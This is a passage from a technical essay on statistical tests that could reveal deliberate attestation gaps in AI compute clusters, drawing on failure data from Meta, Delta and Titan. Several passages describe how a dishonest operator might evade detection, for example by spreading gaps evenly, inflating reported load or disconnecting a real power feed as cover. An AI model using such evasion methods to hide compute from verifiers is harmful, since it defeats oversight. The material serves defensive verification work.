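where *m*_*i* is the expected count for pod *i*. For a Poisson count, (*y* − *m*)² and *y* both average *m*, so each term in the sum averages zero. The denominator is the standard deviation of the sum. Without overdispersion *T* approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and a value above 1.64 rejects the Poisson model at the 5% level. In the example the numerator is 772 − 390 and the denominator is √3,042, so *T* is about 6.9.

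The score test checks for departures from the Poisson distribution towards the negative binomial, which describes a Poisson count whose rate varies from unit to unit. The negative binomial has mean *m* and variance *m* + *m*²/κ. A small κ means the units differ a lot, and as κ grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. A mean of 3.9 and a variance of 7.8 correspond to a κ of 3.9.

Insurers choose between the same two models when they forecast claims. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026) compares them using twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the data are under the best-fitting negative binomial than under the best-fitting Poisson. The Poisson model is at the edge of the negative binomial family, where κ is infinite. Without overdispersion, the statistic is therefore zero half the time and follows a chi-squared distribution with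 one degree of freedom the other half. The analyst must halve the usual p-value, so a 5% test rejects the Poisson model when the statistic is above 2.71 instead of 3.84.

All these reference distributions are approximations, and they are less accurate far out in the tails and when counts are small. A node in the invented cluster averages only 0.195 gaps a month. For counts this small, the verifier can instead simulate scattering 390 gaps at random over 2,000 nodes a few thousand times and count how often the index is at least as high as the one observed.

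### Lemon nodes

By any of these tests, the Poisson model fails for the example. But a small number of defective nodes can produce the same result.

Suppose 24 of the 2,000 nodes, or 1.2%, are lemons that fail 30 times as often as the others, while the total stays at 390 gaps a month. A lemon then averages 4.3 gaps and a sound node 0.14, so each lemon adds about 4.2 expected gaps to its pod. If the lemons are scattered at random, the number in a pod has a variance of about 0.24, so they add 4.2² × 0.24, or about 4.2, to the Poisson variance of 3.9. The dispersion index is then about 2.1 without any tampering, slightly more than in the example.

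Lemon nodes would also set off the alarm at ten gaps per pod too often, about five times a month compared with 0.7 times if all nodes were alike.

The 1.2% share comes from Meta's larger cluster, but the factor of 30 is an assumption, and it strongly affects the index. With a factor of 20 the index would be about 1.6, and with a factor of 10 only about 1.15. A verifier therefore needs to know how bad the bad nodes are as well as how many there are.

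To find Meta's lemons, Kokolis and colleagues used seven signals for each node:

- the number of distinct jobs whose users had excluded it
- the number of different GPU error codes it had logged
- its repair tickets
- the number of times it had left the scheduler's pool of available nodes
- the failures it had caused in jobs spanning several nodes
- the failures it had caused in jobs running on it alone
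- its failure rate on those single-node jobs

They set the thresholds by hand, using a 28-day snapshot of RSC-1. The method flagged 40 nodes, 24 on RSC-1 and 16 on RSC-2, with an accuracy above 85%. The most common root causes were faulty GPUs (28%) and memory modules (21%). Detecting the lemons cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. Users had excluded many nodes themselves, but their exclusions did not correlate strongly with failures.

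Almost all these signals come from the operator's records, and a verifier has only the gaps. In the example, a rule that flags any node with three or more gaps in 30 days would still catch about 19 of the 24 lemons and flag only about one sound node. However, it would also flag a node that the operator had disconnected three times on purpose, so the list is best used to decide which nodes to inspect. An inspector can run diagnostics on a flagged node or ask the operator to replace it, after which the gaps should stop. At Meta, more than 85% of the flagged nodes failed a test, so even an honest operator would probably have a few flagged nodes with nothing visibly wrong.

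Delta's records contain a much more extreme case. On its 848 A40 and A100 GPUs, Cui and colleagues counted 38,905 uncontained memory errors, in which the chip fails to confine the damage from a memory fault. These made up 61% of all errors in that part of the study. Only four GPUs had uncontained errors, and one of them produced 99% of the total. The dispersion index for this type of error, counted by GPU, is about 38,000. When Cui and colleagues left out the worst GPU for each type of error, the average time between errors on a node rose from 67 hours to 190.

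### Counting each fault once

An index of 38,000 reflects one fault counted many times. In May 2022, an uncontained memory error on Delta persisted for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset, and it filled the log with more than a million duplicate entries.

Cui and colleagues had already merged identical messages from one GPU that came within five seconds of each other. Each repeat restarts the five seconds, so a single merged error can last for minutes or hours, though the analysis cuts it off after a day. Windows of up to 20 seconds gave much the same results. Nearly 39,000 errors remained after merging. A five-second window removes repeated log lines but is much too short to reduce a lasting defect to a single event.

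The effect of repeats on the dispersion index is easy to calculate. Suppose faults follow a Poisson process and each fault produces *K* gaps, where *K* can vary. The index of the gap counts is then

E[*K*²] / E[*K*]

where E denotes an average over faults. If a verifier counts chips instead of nodes, every node failure appears as eight gaps and the index is 64/8, or 8. Rare large faults have a similar effect. Suppose the invented cluster has 370 faults a month that each silence one node, plus an average of one switch failure that silences all twenty nodes of a pod. That still makes 390 gaps, but the index is (370 + 400)/390, or about 2.

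A merging rule for attestations has to work on a longer timescale than Delta's. It could treat all the chips in a node as one unit, join two gaps on the same node if less than a day separates them, and combine gaps that begin in the same hour on nodes behind the same switch. The verifier should fix these windows before looking at the data. It can then repeat the test with windows half as long and twice as long, as Cui and colleagues did with their windows of seconds, to see whether the result depends on the choice.

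Merging can also hide tampering, because an operator who disconnects twenty nodes at once would leave a single event in the merged table, just as a failed switch would. The verifier should therefore keep each event's node count and duration in the table and examine them separately.

### Testing the excess over a trusted baseline

Even after merging, most real clusters would probably fail the Poisson test because their nodes differ. It is more useful to test whether gaps at a site are spread more unevenly than at sites where the verifier has good reason to rule out tampering, such as those inspectors have checked.

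The first step is to allow for known differences between units. A regression fitted to the trusted sites can give each pod an expected count:

*m*_*i* = (node-days) × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × age + *b*₂ × chip model + *b*₃ × load)

In practice, age may need a more flexible curve, and each chip model gets its own coefficient. Leaving out age can be a serious mistake. In the earlier example of ageing pods, a new pod averaged 10.8 gaps in its first month and an older pod averaged 3.7. If half the pods in a cluster are new and half are old, this difference alone gives a dispersion index of about 2.7.

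If the verifier fits the regression to the same counts it tests, the dispersion test still works, but the fitted values *m*_*i* replace the overall mean and the chi-squared distribution loses one degree of freedom for each fitted coefficient. *Evaluating Aggregated Relational Data Models with Simple Diagnostics* (2026) applies this test to a survey in Ukraine that asked people how many members of various groups they knew. Counts for some groups, such as people named Pavlo, were close to Poisson, while others were strongly overdispersed. A verifier could similarly test missed reports, lasting silences and reset records separately, since one form of gap may be overdispersed even if another is close to Poisson.

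The second step is to estimate from the trusted sites how much spread remains after these adjustments, and to build it into the null model. With a negative binomial baseline the probability of *k* gaps is

P(*k*) = [Γ(*k* + κ) / (*k*! Γ(κ))] × [κ/(κ + *m*)]^κ × [*m*/(κ + *m*)]^*k*

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. If trusted pods have a mean of 3.9 and a κ of 3.9, alarms for single pods look quite different from before.

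| Raise an alarm if a pod has at least | False alarms per 30 days, Poisson baseline | False alarms per 30 days, negative binomial baseline | Chance of missing a pod with four deliberate gaps, negative binomial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 gaps | 4.5 | 10.6 | 52% |
| 10 gaps | 0.7 | 4.3 | 76% |
| 12 gaps | 0.07 | 1.6 | 89% |
| 14 gaps | 0.006 | 0.6 | 96% |

Under the Poisson model, a threshold of ten gaps gives 0.7 false alarms a month. The verifier now has to raise the threshold to 14 gaps to keep false alarms that low, and it then misses the pod with four deliberate gaps 96% of the time.

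For the whole site, the test statistic becomes

*X*² = Σ (*y*_*i* − *m*_*i*)² / (*m*_*i* + *m*_*i*²/κ)

A site with a variance of 7.8 scores 99, exactly what the baseline predicts. Suppose another site has the same mean but a variance of 11.7, so its index is 3. Against the Poisson model this is 14 standard deviations too high. Against the baseline the site scores 148.5, where about 100 would be normal and the standard deviation is about 19, so it is only about 2.6 standard deviations too high. (The ordinary chi-squared distribution would give a standard deviation of 14, which is too small because negative binomial counts have heavier tails. Simulation from the baseline avoids the problem.)

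This result also depends on how well the verifier knows κ. One month of data from a single trusted site with 100 pods would estimate an index of 2 with a standard error of about 0.3. The true index could easily be 2.6, which would make a site with an index of 3 look fairly ordinary. More months of data from the same site add less information than they seem to, because many of the lemons will be the same.

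If the verifier has several months of data, it can use a random-effects model, which gives each node its own lasting failure rate and lets the site-wide rate vary from month to month. This helps separate chronically unreliable nodes from new problems. A node that has failed four times a month for a year is probably defective, but it is harder to explain why a group of nodes with clean records would suddenly start to fail.

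The negative binomial shape is an assumption that the verifier should check at the trusted sites. *Root Causal Inference from Single Cell RNA Sequencing with the Negative Binomial* (2023) provides a test of whether counts follow a negative binomial. The test adds adjustable terms to the distribution and rejects the negative binomial if the data show that those terms are needed. It was developed for gene-expression counts, but the calculation doesn't depend on what the counts represent.

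An outside baseline also avoids the problem that a site's own average would already include any deliberate gaps. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) illustrates this problem with invented data, in which 950 of 10,000 people had one accident, 50 had two and 3 had three. If theory had set the average at 0.1 accidents per person in advance, a fit this bad or worse would occur by chance 32% of the time. When the average was estimated from the data, that figure rose to over 90%, because the estimated average already reflected part of the discrepancy.

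A dishonest operator can also exploit the adjustments. If heavier load predicts more gaps, an operator with unexplained gaps can report a heavier load, which the verifier cannot easily check. The verifier could run the test with and without the load term. If a result disappears only when the load term is included, the verifier could treat it as unresolved.

### Units that differ and events that spread

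If a site still has more gaps than a good baseline predicts, a few nodes may be unusually prone to gaps, or each gap may make the next one more likely. Counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Greenwood and Yule studied accidents and repeated attacks of disease. One of their data sets covers five weeks of accidents among nearly 650 women who made six-inch shells in a munitions factory.

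| Accidents | Women | Poisson prediction | Negative binomial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The counts have a dispersion index of about 1.5. Compared with the Poisson prediction, too many women had no accidents and too many had three or more.

Greenwood and Yule considered two explanations. In the first, all the women started with the same risk, and having an accident changed a woman's later risk. In the second, some women were more liable to accidents from the start, and one accident had no effect on the next. They derived the negative binomial from the second by letting the accident rate vary between people according to what statisticians now call a gamma distribution. They also worked out formulas for the first but found them too laborious for general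 use. They thought both factors were doubtless at work.

Three years later Eggenberger and Pólya derived the same distribution from the opposite assumption, that each event raises the chance of further events. William Feller pointed out the coincidence in 1943. Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016) review this history in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* and explain that writers used to call the two cases "false" and "true" contagion. A third derivation of the negative binomial assumes that events arrive in groups of random size.

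For the pods with a mean of 3.9 and a variance of 7.8, all three mechanisms can produce exactly the same distribution of monthly counts.

| Mechanism | Values that give a mean of 3.9 and a variance of 7.8 | Possible innocent cause | Possible deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pods differ | Steady rates that vary between pods, with a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 2.0 gaps a month | Lemon nodes | The operator keeps using the same pods for hidden work |
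| Gaps trigger gaps | A rate that starts at 0.09 gaps a day and rises by 0.023 after each gap | A faulty job that restarts on other nodes | The operator grows bolder after each gap that brings no inspection |
| Gaps arrive in groups | 2.7 faults a month, each causing 1.44 gaps on average | Failures of shared equipment | The operator disconnects several nodes together |

Collecting more pods would pin down the mean and κ more precisely, but it would never show which row of the table was correct.

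Triggered failures do occur in AI clusters. At Meta, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed when a node stopped responding, and the scheduler restarted it 35 times, interrupting 548 other jobs. Most interrupted jobs would not cause attestation gaps, but a job that crashes nodes could cause gaps wherever the scheduler restarts it.

The dates of the gaps can sometimes show whether gaps trigger more gaps or pods simply have different rates. If gaps trigger gaps at the rates in the table, the average pod's rate doubles over the month, and about 59% of its gaps fall in the second half. If pods have different but constant rates, each half should get about 50%. But if pods have different rates that all double over the month because of ageing or a heavier workload, and the growth is steady, the process is statistically identical to the triggered one, including in the timing of the gaps. The verifier can then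 tell them apart only if it knows from other evidence how the underlying rate was changing.

Snapshots are even less informative. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) points out that an analyst who observes connected units at only one moment cannot know whether the first affected the second, the second affected the first, or something unobserved affected both. A verifier that sees two silent nodes in a monthly summary has the same problem, while hourly records might at least show which node went silent first.

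Credit analysts face a modern version of this problem, because companies may default together either when one drags down another or when a bad economy hurts them all. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) fits annual default counts with a null model in which the underlying default probability varies freely from year to year, then adds contagion. Any contagion seemed to affect mainly the extreme years and to account for little of the overall variance. Evidence for it was much weaker among investment-grade companies. The paper describes its null model as deliberately conservative, since yearly fluctuations can absorb variation that contagion might have caused. Similarly, a verifier who lets the baseline rate vary freely between sites and months will raise fewer false alarms, but the model can also treat deliberate gaps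 as ordinary variation.

### Gaps that are too regular

Gaps can also be spread too evenly. Underdispersion, a dispersion index below 1, may be a sign that somebody is following a schedule. With 100 pods and a Poisson null model, an index below about 0.78 would occur by chance 5% of the time.

Suppose faults follow the Poisson model at 3.9 gaps per pod, and an operator adds exactly four gaps to every pod each month, thinking an even spread will attract no attention. The mean rises to 7.9, but the variance stays at 3.9 because every pod gets the same number of extra gaps. The index falls to 0.49, and the chance of an index this low without tampering is less than one in 100,000.

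But if lemon nodes had already raised the variance to 7.8, the same four gaps would bring the index to 7.8/7.9, or 0.99. The dispersion test would not flag the cluster, even though half of all its gaps were deliberate. A verifier who knew what rate to expect could compare the total of 790 gaps with the expected 390. But a doubling might not seem remarkable, since the rates on Meta's two clusters differ by a factor of 2.8.

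The shape of the distribution is still unusual, because no pod in this cluster has fewer than four gaps. A Poisson model with a mean of 7.9 predicts four or five such pods, and the chance of having none is about 1%. The dispersion index doesn't detect this because it uses only the mean and the variance. In *A note on goodness of fit testing for the Poisson distribution*, Khurodze and Roberts (2025) find more generally that the standard dispersion test separates the Poisson well from binomial and negative binomial alternatives, but that tests of the whole distribution do much better against some other realistic ones.

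Newer tests may help detect both overdispersion and underdispersion. *On new tests for the Poisson distribution based on empirical weight functions* (2024) reports simulations in which one new test had the highest power against 7 of 14 overdispersed alternatives. Against one of the negative binomials, the dispersion index had more power than that test by one percentage point. With samples of 100, the number of pods in the invented cluster, no competing test had higher power than a related test against underdispersed alternatives.

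Regular gaps can have innocent causes as well. Some equipment becomes more likely to fail the longer it has run since its last failure, which spaces its failures more evenly. *Count Models Based on Weibull Interarrival Times* (2013) builds a count model in which the hazard can rise or fall with the time since the last event. If the intervals between failures follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2, the index of dispersion of a unit's counts over a long period is about 0.27. With the shapes of 0.7 to 0.8 found at Los Alamos, the index is between 1.6 and 2.1, so a hazard that falls with the time since the last failure can produce overdispersion even without lemons.

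Rolling maintenance is probably the most common reason for regular gaps. An operator that reboots every node once a month to install updates adds about twenty evenly spread gaps to each pod, enough to push the index well below 1. As with other announced maintenance, the verifier can set these gaps aside, but it should check how long each reboot lasted. If a ten-minute update took six hours, the node could have been used for something else in that time.

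## Testing whether gaps cluster by node, rack or pod

The dispersion index depends only on how many gaps each pod has. It would not change if two pods swapped places, or if all of a pod's gaps fell on a single node. Tests for clustering also use the positions of the gaps to check whether neighbouring nodes have gaps together more often than expected by chance. Their results need careful interpretation, because equipment that shares a switch or a power feed also fails together without tampering.

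### Two kinds of distance

A verifier has to decide whether "near" means physically close or close in the network, because these can be quite different sets of nodes. Nodes that stand side by side share the same warm air and often the same power feed. Nodes separated by few network hops share switches and tend to work on the same jobs.

On Titan they were. Its 200 cabinets stood in 8 rows and 25 columns, but the cables ran to every other cabinet, which kept the longest cable short. In the layout that Clark and colleagues describe, the cable loop visits row 1, then rows 2, 4, 6, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and returns to row 1. Rows 3 and 4 are next to each other on the floor but three steps apart on the loop. If two cabinets have positions *a* and *b* on a loop of *n*, the number of steps between them is

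*d*(*a*, *b*) = min(|*a* − *b*|, *n* − |*a* − *b*|)

Network distance is simpler in the invented cluster, where two nodes either share a rack, share only a pod, or share neither. But a modern cluster may have more than one network. The Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied have an Ethernet network for scheduling and storage and a separate, faster one for training traffic. A pod in those clusters is ten racks that share part of the faster network. Attestations would presumably travel over the Ethernet, so a failed switch on the training network could stop a job without interrupting any attestations. A verifier therefore needs a map of both networks as well as a floor plan, and should run each test with each kind of distance.

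### Counting pairs of gaps

A permutation test compares the real arrangement of gaps with random rearrangements of the same data. To test for clustering by pod, the verifier can proceed as follows:

1. Count the pairs of gaps that come from different nodes in the same pod.
2. Assign the nodes to random positions in the building, letting each node keep its own gaps, and count the pairs again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
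4. Add one to the number of shuffles that match or exceed the real count, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

The 390 gaps in the invented cluster form 75,855 pairs. If all nodes are alike, about 38 of these pairs should be on the same node. Two different nodes share a pod with probability 19/1,999, so about 721 of the pairs on different nodes should share a pod by chance, with a standard deviation of about 27. The same calculation for racks gives about 38 pairs on different nodes in the same rack, with a standard deviation of about 6.

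Lemon nodes do not set off this test, because each keeps its own gaps wherever the shuffle puts it. This allows the verifier to separate two explanations for a dispersion index of about 2. If 24 scattered lemons are responsible, the number of same-node pairs rises from 38 to about 247, but the number of pairs from different nodes in the same pod still averages about 720. If whole pods have different rates, that number rises to about 908, which is seven standard deviations too high. (Lemons also double the standard deviation, to about 56. The shuffles allow for this automatically, whereas a formula based on the Poisson model would not.)

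The test is poor at finding a single bad pod. Suppose one pod has 12 gaps on 12 different nodes and the other 378 gaps are scattered at random. The expected count is about 750, only one standard deviation above 721. Counting pairs is better at detecting slight clustering in many pods.

Differences in age can distort this test, as they did the dispersion test, so the verifier should shuffle nodes only among others of similar age and the same chip model. To look for clustering by rack that pods don't explain, it can restrict the shuffling to nodes in the same pod. But if all the new nodes are in one pod, shuffling them among themselves keeps them all in that pod, and the test can't distinguish the effect of age from the effect of the pod.

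Google's engineers applied a similar idea to single bursts of failures. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010) treats failures as one burst if each begins within two minutes of the next, then compares the burst with randomly chosen nodes. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the definition of the resulting "rack affinity". A burst scores higher when more of its failures fall in the same rack. Its affinity is the probability that the same number of random nodes would score lower, plus half the probability that they would score the same. In the invented cluster, two nodes that fail together in one rack have an affinity of 0.9997, and two in different racks have an affinity of almost exactly 0.5. At Google, only 3% of bursts with more than ten nodes had every node in a different rack.

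A verifier that issues challenges hourly cannot use a two-minute window. Each month, about 105 pairs of unrelated gaps in the invented cluster begin within the same hour, so a shared starting hour is weak evidence that two gaps are connected.

### Searching for the worst group

Martin Kulldorff's spatial scan statistic, published in 1997, looks for the group with the most striking excess. Epidemiologists use it to search for clusters of disease, and SaTScan is the standard software for it. *Spatial and space–time clustering of childhood acute leukaemia in France*, for example, moved a circle across the country, varying its size up to a limit of 10% of the population. To search in time as well, the method replaces the circle with a cylinder. NKU's *Kulldorff's Spatial Scan Statistic* describes the cylinder as growing in both space and time up to a set limit.

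In a data centre the candidate groups can be racks, pods, rows of cabinets or sets of neighbouring pods. For a group with *c* gaps where *e* would be average, out of *C* gaps at the whole site, the score is

log LR = *c* ln(*c*/*e*) + (*C* − *c*) ln((*C* − *c*)/(*C* − *e*))

if *c* is greater than *e*, and zero otherwise. LR is the likelihood ratio between two explanations: that the group has a higher rate than the rest of the site, and that every node has the same rate.

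Suppose one pod has 12 gaps and the average pod has 3.9. Its score is 5.5, so the data are about 240 times more probable if this pod has its own higher rate than if all pods share one rate. This ratio overstates the evidence, because the verifier picked this pod for having the most gaps of the 100.

The verifier uses simulation to correct for the search. It scatters 390 gaps at random over the 2,000 nodes, runs the entire scan and records the highest score. It repeats this 999 times and finds the share of simulations in which the highest score is at least 5.5. If pods are the only candidate groups, that share is about 7%, because under the Poisson model at least one of the 100 pods reaches 12 gaps in about 7% of months.

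The more candidate groups a verifier scans, the harder it is to find a significant cluster. A rack averages 0.39 gaps, so a rack with four gaps scores 5.7, slightly more than the pod with 12. Chance alone produces at least one such rack in about half of all months. Scanning racks as well as pods would therefore raise that pod's p-value from 0.07 to about 0.54.

The null model matters even more than the choice of groups. Under a negative binomial with the same mean as the Poisson model and a variance of 7.8, at least one pod reaches 12 gaps in about 80% of months. To keep false alarms below 5% of months, a scan of pods alone needs a threshold of 13 gaps under the Poisson model and 19 under the negative binomial. With the higher threshold, an operator could add ten gaps to an average pod without triggering an alarm.

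Fitting a negative binomial to each pod still treats the pods as independent. If neighbouring pods share cooling, their rates will rise and fall together, which also produces false clusters. *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic* (2007) shows, in theory and by simulation, that the classical scan finds too many clusters when there is either overdispersion or spatial correlation. In the simulations of *Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic* (2019), the false-alarm rate rose sharply as the correlation increased. When the correlation was high and the true cluster only moderately strong, the classical scan also tended to put the cluster in the wrong place, which could send an inspector to a healthy pod next to the one with deliberate gaps.

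Both papers deal with this by modelling the correlation. *A Bayesian shared-frailty spatial scan statistic model for time-to-event data* (2022) takes a similar approach to lifetimes, which would suit chips that have stopped reporting permanently. It gives each place a "frailty", a hidden factor that raises or lowers the hazard of every unit there, so a cluster has to stand out from the ordinary differences between places. The verifier would have to estimate the size of those differences at trusted sites, as with κ in the negative binomial.

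The scan can also follow cable connections. TreeScan, SaTScan's companion program, searches the branches of a tree, such as the one formed by nodes, racks and pods. For networks with loops, like Titan's, *An up to date review of scan statistics* covers versions that work on general graphs.

### Gaps close in both place and time

The Knox test counts pairs of gaps that are near each other in both place and time. Epidemiologists use it to look for signs of infection, since an infectious disease should produce cases that are close together on the map and in the calendar. *Spatiotemporal analysis and the characteristics of the case transmission network*, a study of early COVID-19 cases in a Chinese province, writes the statistic as

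*X* = Σ *a*_*ij* *b*_*ij*

where the sum covers all pairs of cases. Here *a*_*ij* is 1 if cases *i* and *j* are close in place and 0 if not, and *b*_*ij* does the same for time.

Suppose the verifier defines "close" as different nodes in the same pod and within 24 hours. A month of invented data might look like this:

| | Begin within 24 hours | Begin further apart | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
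| Same pod | 75 | 646 | 721 |
| Different pods | 4,896 | 70,200 | 75,096 |
| All pairs | 4,971 | 70,846 | 75,817 |

If place and time were unrelated, the number of pairs close in both would be about 721 × 4,971 / 75,817, or 47. *Exploratory space-time analysis of dengue incidence in Trinidad* calculates its expected counts the same way. The observed count of 75 is four standard deviations above 47. To get a p-value, the verifier shuffles the start times among the gaps, keeps the places fixed and recounts the pairs. The French leukaemia study did this 499 times, so its smallest possible p-value was 1 in 500.

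Because the places and times stay the same, only gaps that cluster in a particular pod at a particular time trigger the test. A pod that always has many gaps does not trigger it, and neither does a bad week across the whole site. This makes the Knox test less sensitive than the scan to steady differences in age, cooling or hardware quality.

The test assumes that the same nodes were present throughout. If a new pod enters service on the 20th, all its gaps fall in the last ten days of the month and look like a cluster. *Space–time clustering of childhood high hyperdiploid B-cell precursor acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, a Swedish study, had the same problem with people moving between towns, so it used an "unbiased" version of the test that simulates how the population changed. A verifier could instead simulate gaps in proportion to the number of nodes in service each day.

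*Space-time clustering of childhood central nervous system tumours in Yorkshire, UK* points out that the cut-offs for "close" are arbitrary. Trying several cut-offs means running several tests. The Swedish study chose 54 combinations of distance and time in advance and used a combined test to get one p-value for all of them.

If "close in time" instead means beginning in the same clock hour, only about one pair a month would be close in both place and time by chance. An operator who disconnects five nodes of a pod in the same hour creates ten such pairs, while a single switch failure that silences all 20 nodes creates 190. The test is extremely sensitive to nodes going silent together, but it cannot identify the cause.

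If the verifier first merges simultaneous gaps into single events, the test can look for slower patterns. The COVID-19 study also used a version that counts pairs a fixed time apart. A peak in pairs three hours apart within a pod might come from a technician working along a row, or from a faulty job that crashes one set of nodes after another.

### Common-cause failures

A common-cause failure is a single fault that makes several chips stop attesting at once. Reliability engineers often describe it with a beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables the unit's whole group.

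Even a small β makes simultaneous gaps much more common. If the two nodes in each rack fail independently, each at a rate of 0.0065 a day, both nodes in a rack should go silent in the same hour about once every 19 months across the invented cluster. With β at 5%, this should happen about ten times a month. A verifier who assumes independence would treat almost all of these events as suspicious.

On Delta, some faults spread between chips in the same node. Cui and colleagues counted 2,987 errors on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. Of these, 418 (14%) affected two or more GPUs, though another passage in the paper gives 16%. About 5% affected at least four, and 35 affected all eight GPUs in a node. Clearing an NVLink error requires a GPU reset or a reboot, so one error could leave eight reset records. Counting gaps by node removes this kind of clustering.

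Delta also had eight system-wide outages in 855 days. The network caused three, the file system two and maintenance two, and a tornado caused the other by disturbing the power supply. None came from GPU errors, so the worst attestation gaps at a site may have nothing to do with the reliability of its chips.

A site-wide outage hardly affects the permutation test or a spatial scan, because every pod gains the same number of gaps. But it gives an operator an excuse for missing attestations across the whole site at once, so the verifier should treat it as a separate event and check how long each part of the site took to recover.

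Data on power and cooling faults are scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions that several power events made the model's entire training fleet unusable, but gives no rate. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) classifies 13% of the fault tickets in its data as facility or environmental, 41% as hardware and 46% as software. No public study seems to have tracked how many accelerators fail in the days after a power or cooling fault, which would show how long the effects of one fault can last.

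A site's network design also affects which attestations go missing together. *The Computer System Trail* describes the switch at the top of each rack as often a single point of failure. Alibaba connects each server to two such switches, which, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, prevents a switch fault from cutting off a node. If all of a rack's attestations went missing at a site built this way, a failed switch would be a poor explanation, provided the attestations also had two routes.

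### How much location mattered on Titan

Hardware in one part of a building can also fail more often for years because of its location. The best evidence comes from Titan, although its figures cover permanent failures, not missed reports.

In the model by Min and colleagues, each cabinet lengthens or shortens the lifetimes of its GPUs. On a log scale, these cabinet effects have a standard deviation of 0.13 for lost connections and 0.11 for memory errors. A cabinet one standard deviation worse than average shortens lifetimes by only about 12%, but because the hazard on Titan rose so steeply with age, it roughly doubles the failure rate at any given age. About one cabinet in 24 would have three times the usual rate of lost connections, similar to the invented pod with 12 gaps instead of 3.9.

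The cabinet effects for the two kinds of failure had a correlation of 0.92. Cabinets prone to one kind were nearly always prone to the other, so a cluster in both is not much stronger evidence than a cluster in one.

Some of this came from cooling. GPUs near a wall tended to fail sooner than those near open space. Clark and colleagues, who studied only lost connections, estimate that GPUs in the lowest of a cabinet's three cages typically lasted about 1.9 times as long as those in the top cage, which was furthest from the cooling unit. According to *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025), each cage held up to 32 GPUs that shared immediate cooling and power.

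But floor position did not explain everything. Min and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they arranged the columns in cable order instead of floor order. Clark and colleagues then fitted separate effects for floor distance and cable distance. The variance was 0.022 for the floor and 0.012 for the cables, with wide uncertainty in both. Floor position probably mattered more, but the probability of this under the model was only 73%. The evidence for keeping both effects was much stronger, as the data favoured the model with cable distance over the one without it by a factor of about 170,000.

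Clark and colleagues suggest that job placement explains the cable effect. Titan's scheduler gave each job a mostly unbroken block of the network so that its nodes could communicate quickly. A demanding job would therefore heat nodes that were closely connected by cable, even if they stood in different parts of the room.

### Shared component or working cluster?

When a group of nodes goes silent, the verifier can compare it with two lists, one of nodes that share a component and one of nodes that would be useful together for a computing job. Faults should follow the building's wiring and plumbing, while an operator hiding a job would choose nodes that work well together. If the silent nodes are exactly those behind one switch, a fault is a natural explanation. If they form a well-connected block that cuts across switches and power feeds, it is harder to think of a fault that would silence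 exactly those nodes.

Each explanation makes further predictions that the verifier can check.

| Explanation | Nodes that should go silent | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failed switch | Every node that depends on it, at once | The chips kept running, so their restart counts should not have changed |
| Failed power feed | Every node on the feed, at once | Restart counts should have gone up |
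| Failed cooling loop | Nodes on the loop, probably the hottest first | Temperatures should have risen beforehand |
| Hidden job | A block with fast connections between its nodes | Restart counts should have gone up if the operator loaded altered firmware |

Restart counts are especially useful because the chip can sign them. If an operator blames a switch but every chip restarted during the gap, the explanation is at least incomplete. The verifier can also check some claims against outside records. If the operator blames a tornado, for instance, the local power company should have a record of it.

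Suppose 16 of a pod's 20 nodes send no attestations for nine hours while the other four keep reporting. If one switch carries attestations for the whole pod, its failure should have cut off all 20. The 16 nodes hold 128 chips, a convenient size for a training job. This pattern would be a good reason to investigate, though a partly failed switch or the loss of a power feed that supplies eight of the ten racks could also produce it.

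Kokolis and colleagues report that Meta's scheduler, like Titan's, tries to place the parts of a job near each other on the network. Large training runs exchange so much data that an operator would have a strong reason to place a hidden run the same way. But there is no public data on deliberately missed attestations to show that operators choose nodes this way.

The comparison may not work well, because honest failures can follow working clusters too, as the cable effect on Titan suggests. On Meta's RSC-2, a group of related jobs caused several node failures. A faulty job that crashes all its nodes would leave a well-connected block of gaps that matches no switch or power feed, which is the pattern that counts as suspicious under the argument.

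Many hidden jobs would not need a block of nodes. More than 90% of the jobs on Meta's clusters were smaller than one server, although they used less than 10% of the GPU time. An operator who wanted to run a finished model or many small experiments could use scattered nodes. Someone who diverts chips for export has even less reason to care about network connections and would probably take whatever was easiest to remove, such as whole racks.

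An operator who knows about the comparison can also defeat it by switching off a real power feed, then restarting its nodes on another supply and using them. The silent group then exactly matches the nodes that share that feed. The operator also provides the list of shared components, but the verifier can compare it with the groups that have gone silent together in the past.

The newest machines make the comparison harder. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72, which puts 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack. The rack has 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, and every GPU connects to all 18 switch chips. No field data on how these racks fail appear to be public. If a repair means shutting down the whole rack, one leak would stop attestations from 72 chips, as many as in nine of the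 invented cluster's nodes. The same 72 chips also make an ideal working cluster, because all their traffic can stay inside the rack. When a whole rack stops attesting, the position of the missing nodes no longer helps to tell a fault from tampering, because the nodes that share a component are also the ones most useful for a hidden job.

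## Testing whether gaps follow the phases of a workload

The timing of gaps may help even when their position reveals little. Gaps that cluster around the start, peak, and end of a training run look suspicious because an operator hiding work has reasons to interrupt attestations at those points. Before the start, the operator may need to replace the approved firmware with an altered version. At the peak, the run uses the most chips, so the operator has the most to hide. At the end, the operator may want to erase a log of the work, which leaves a reset record.

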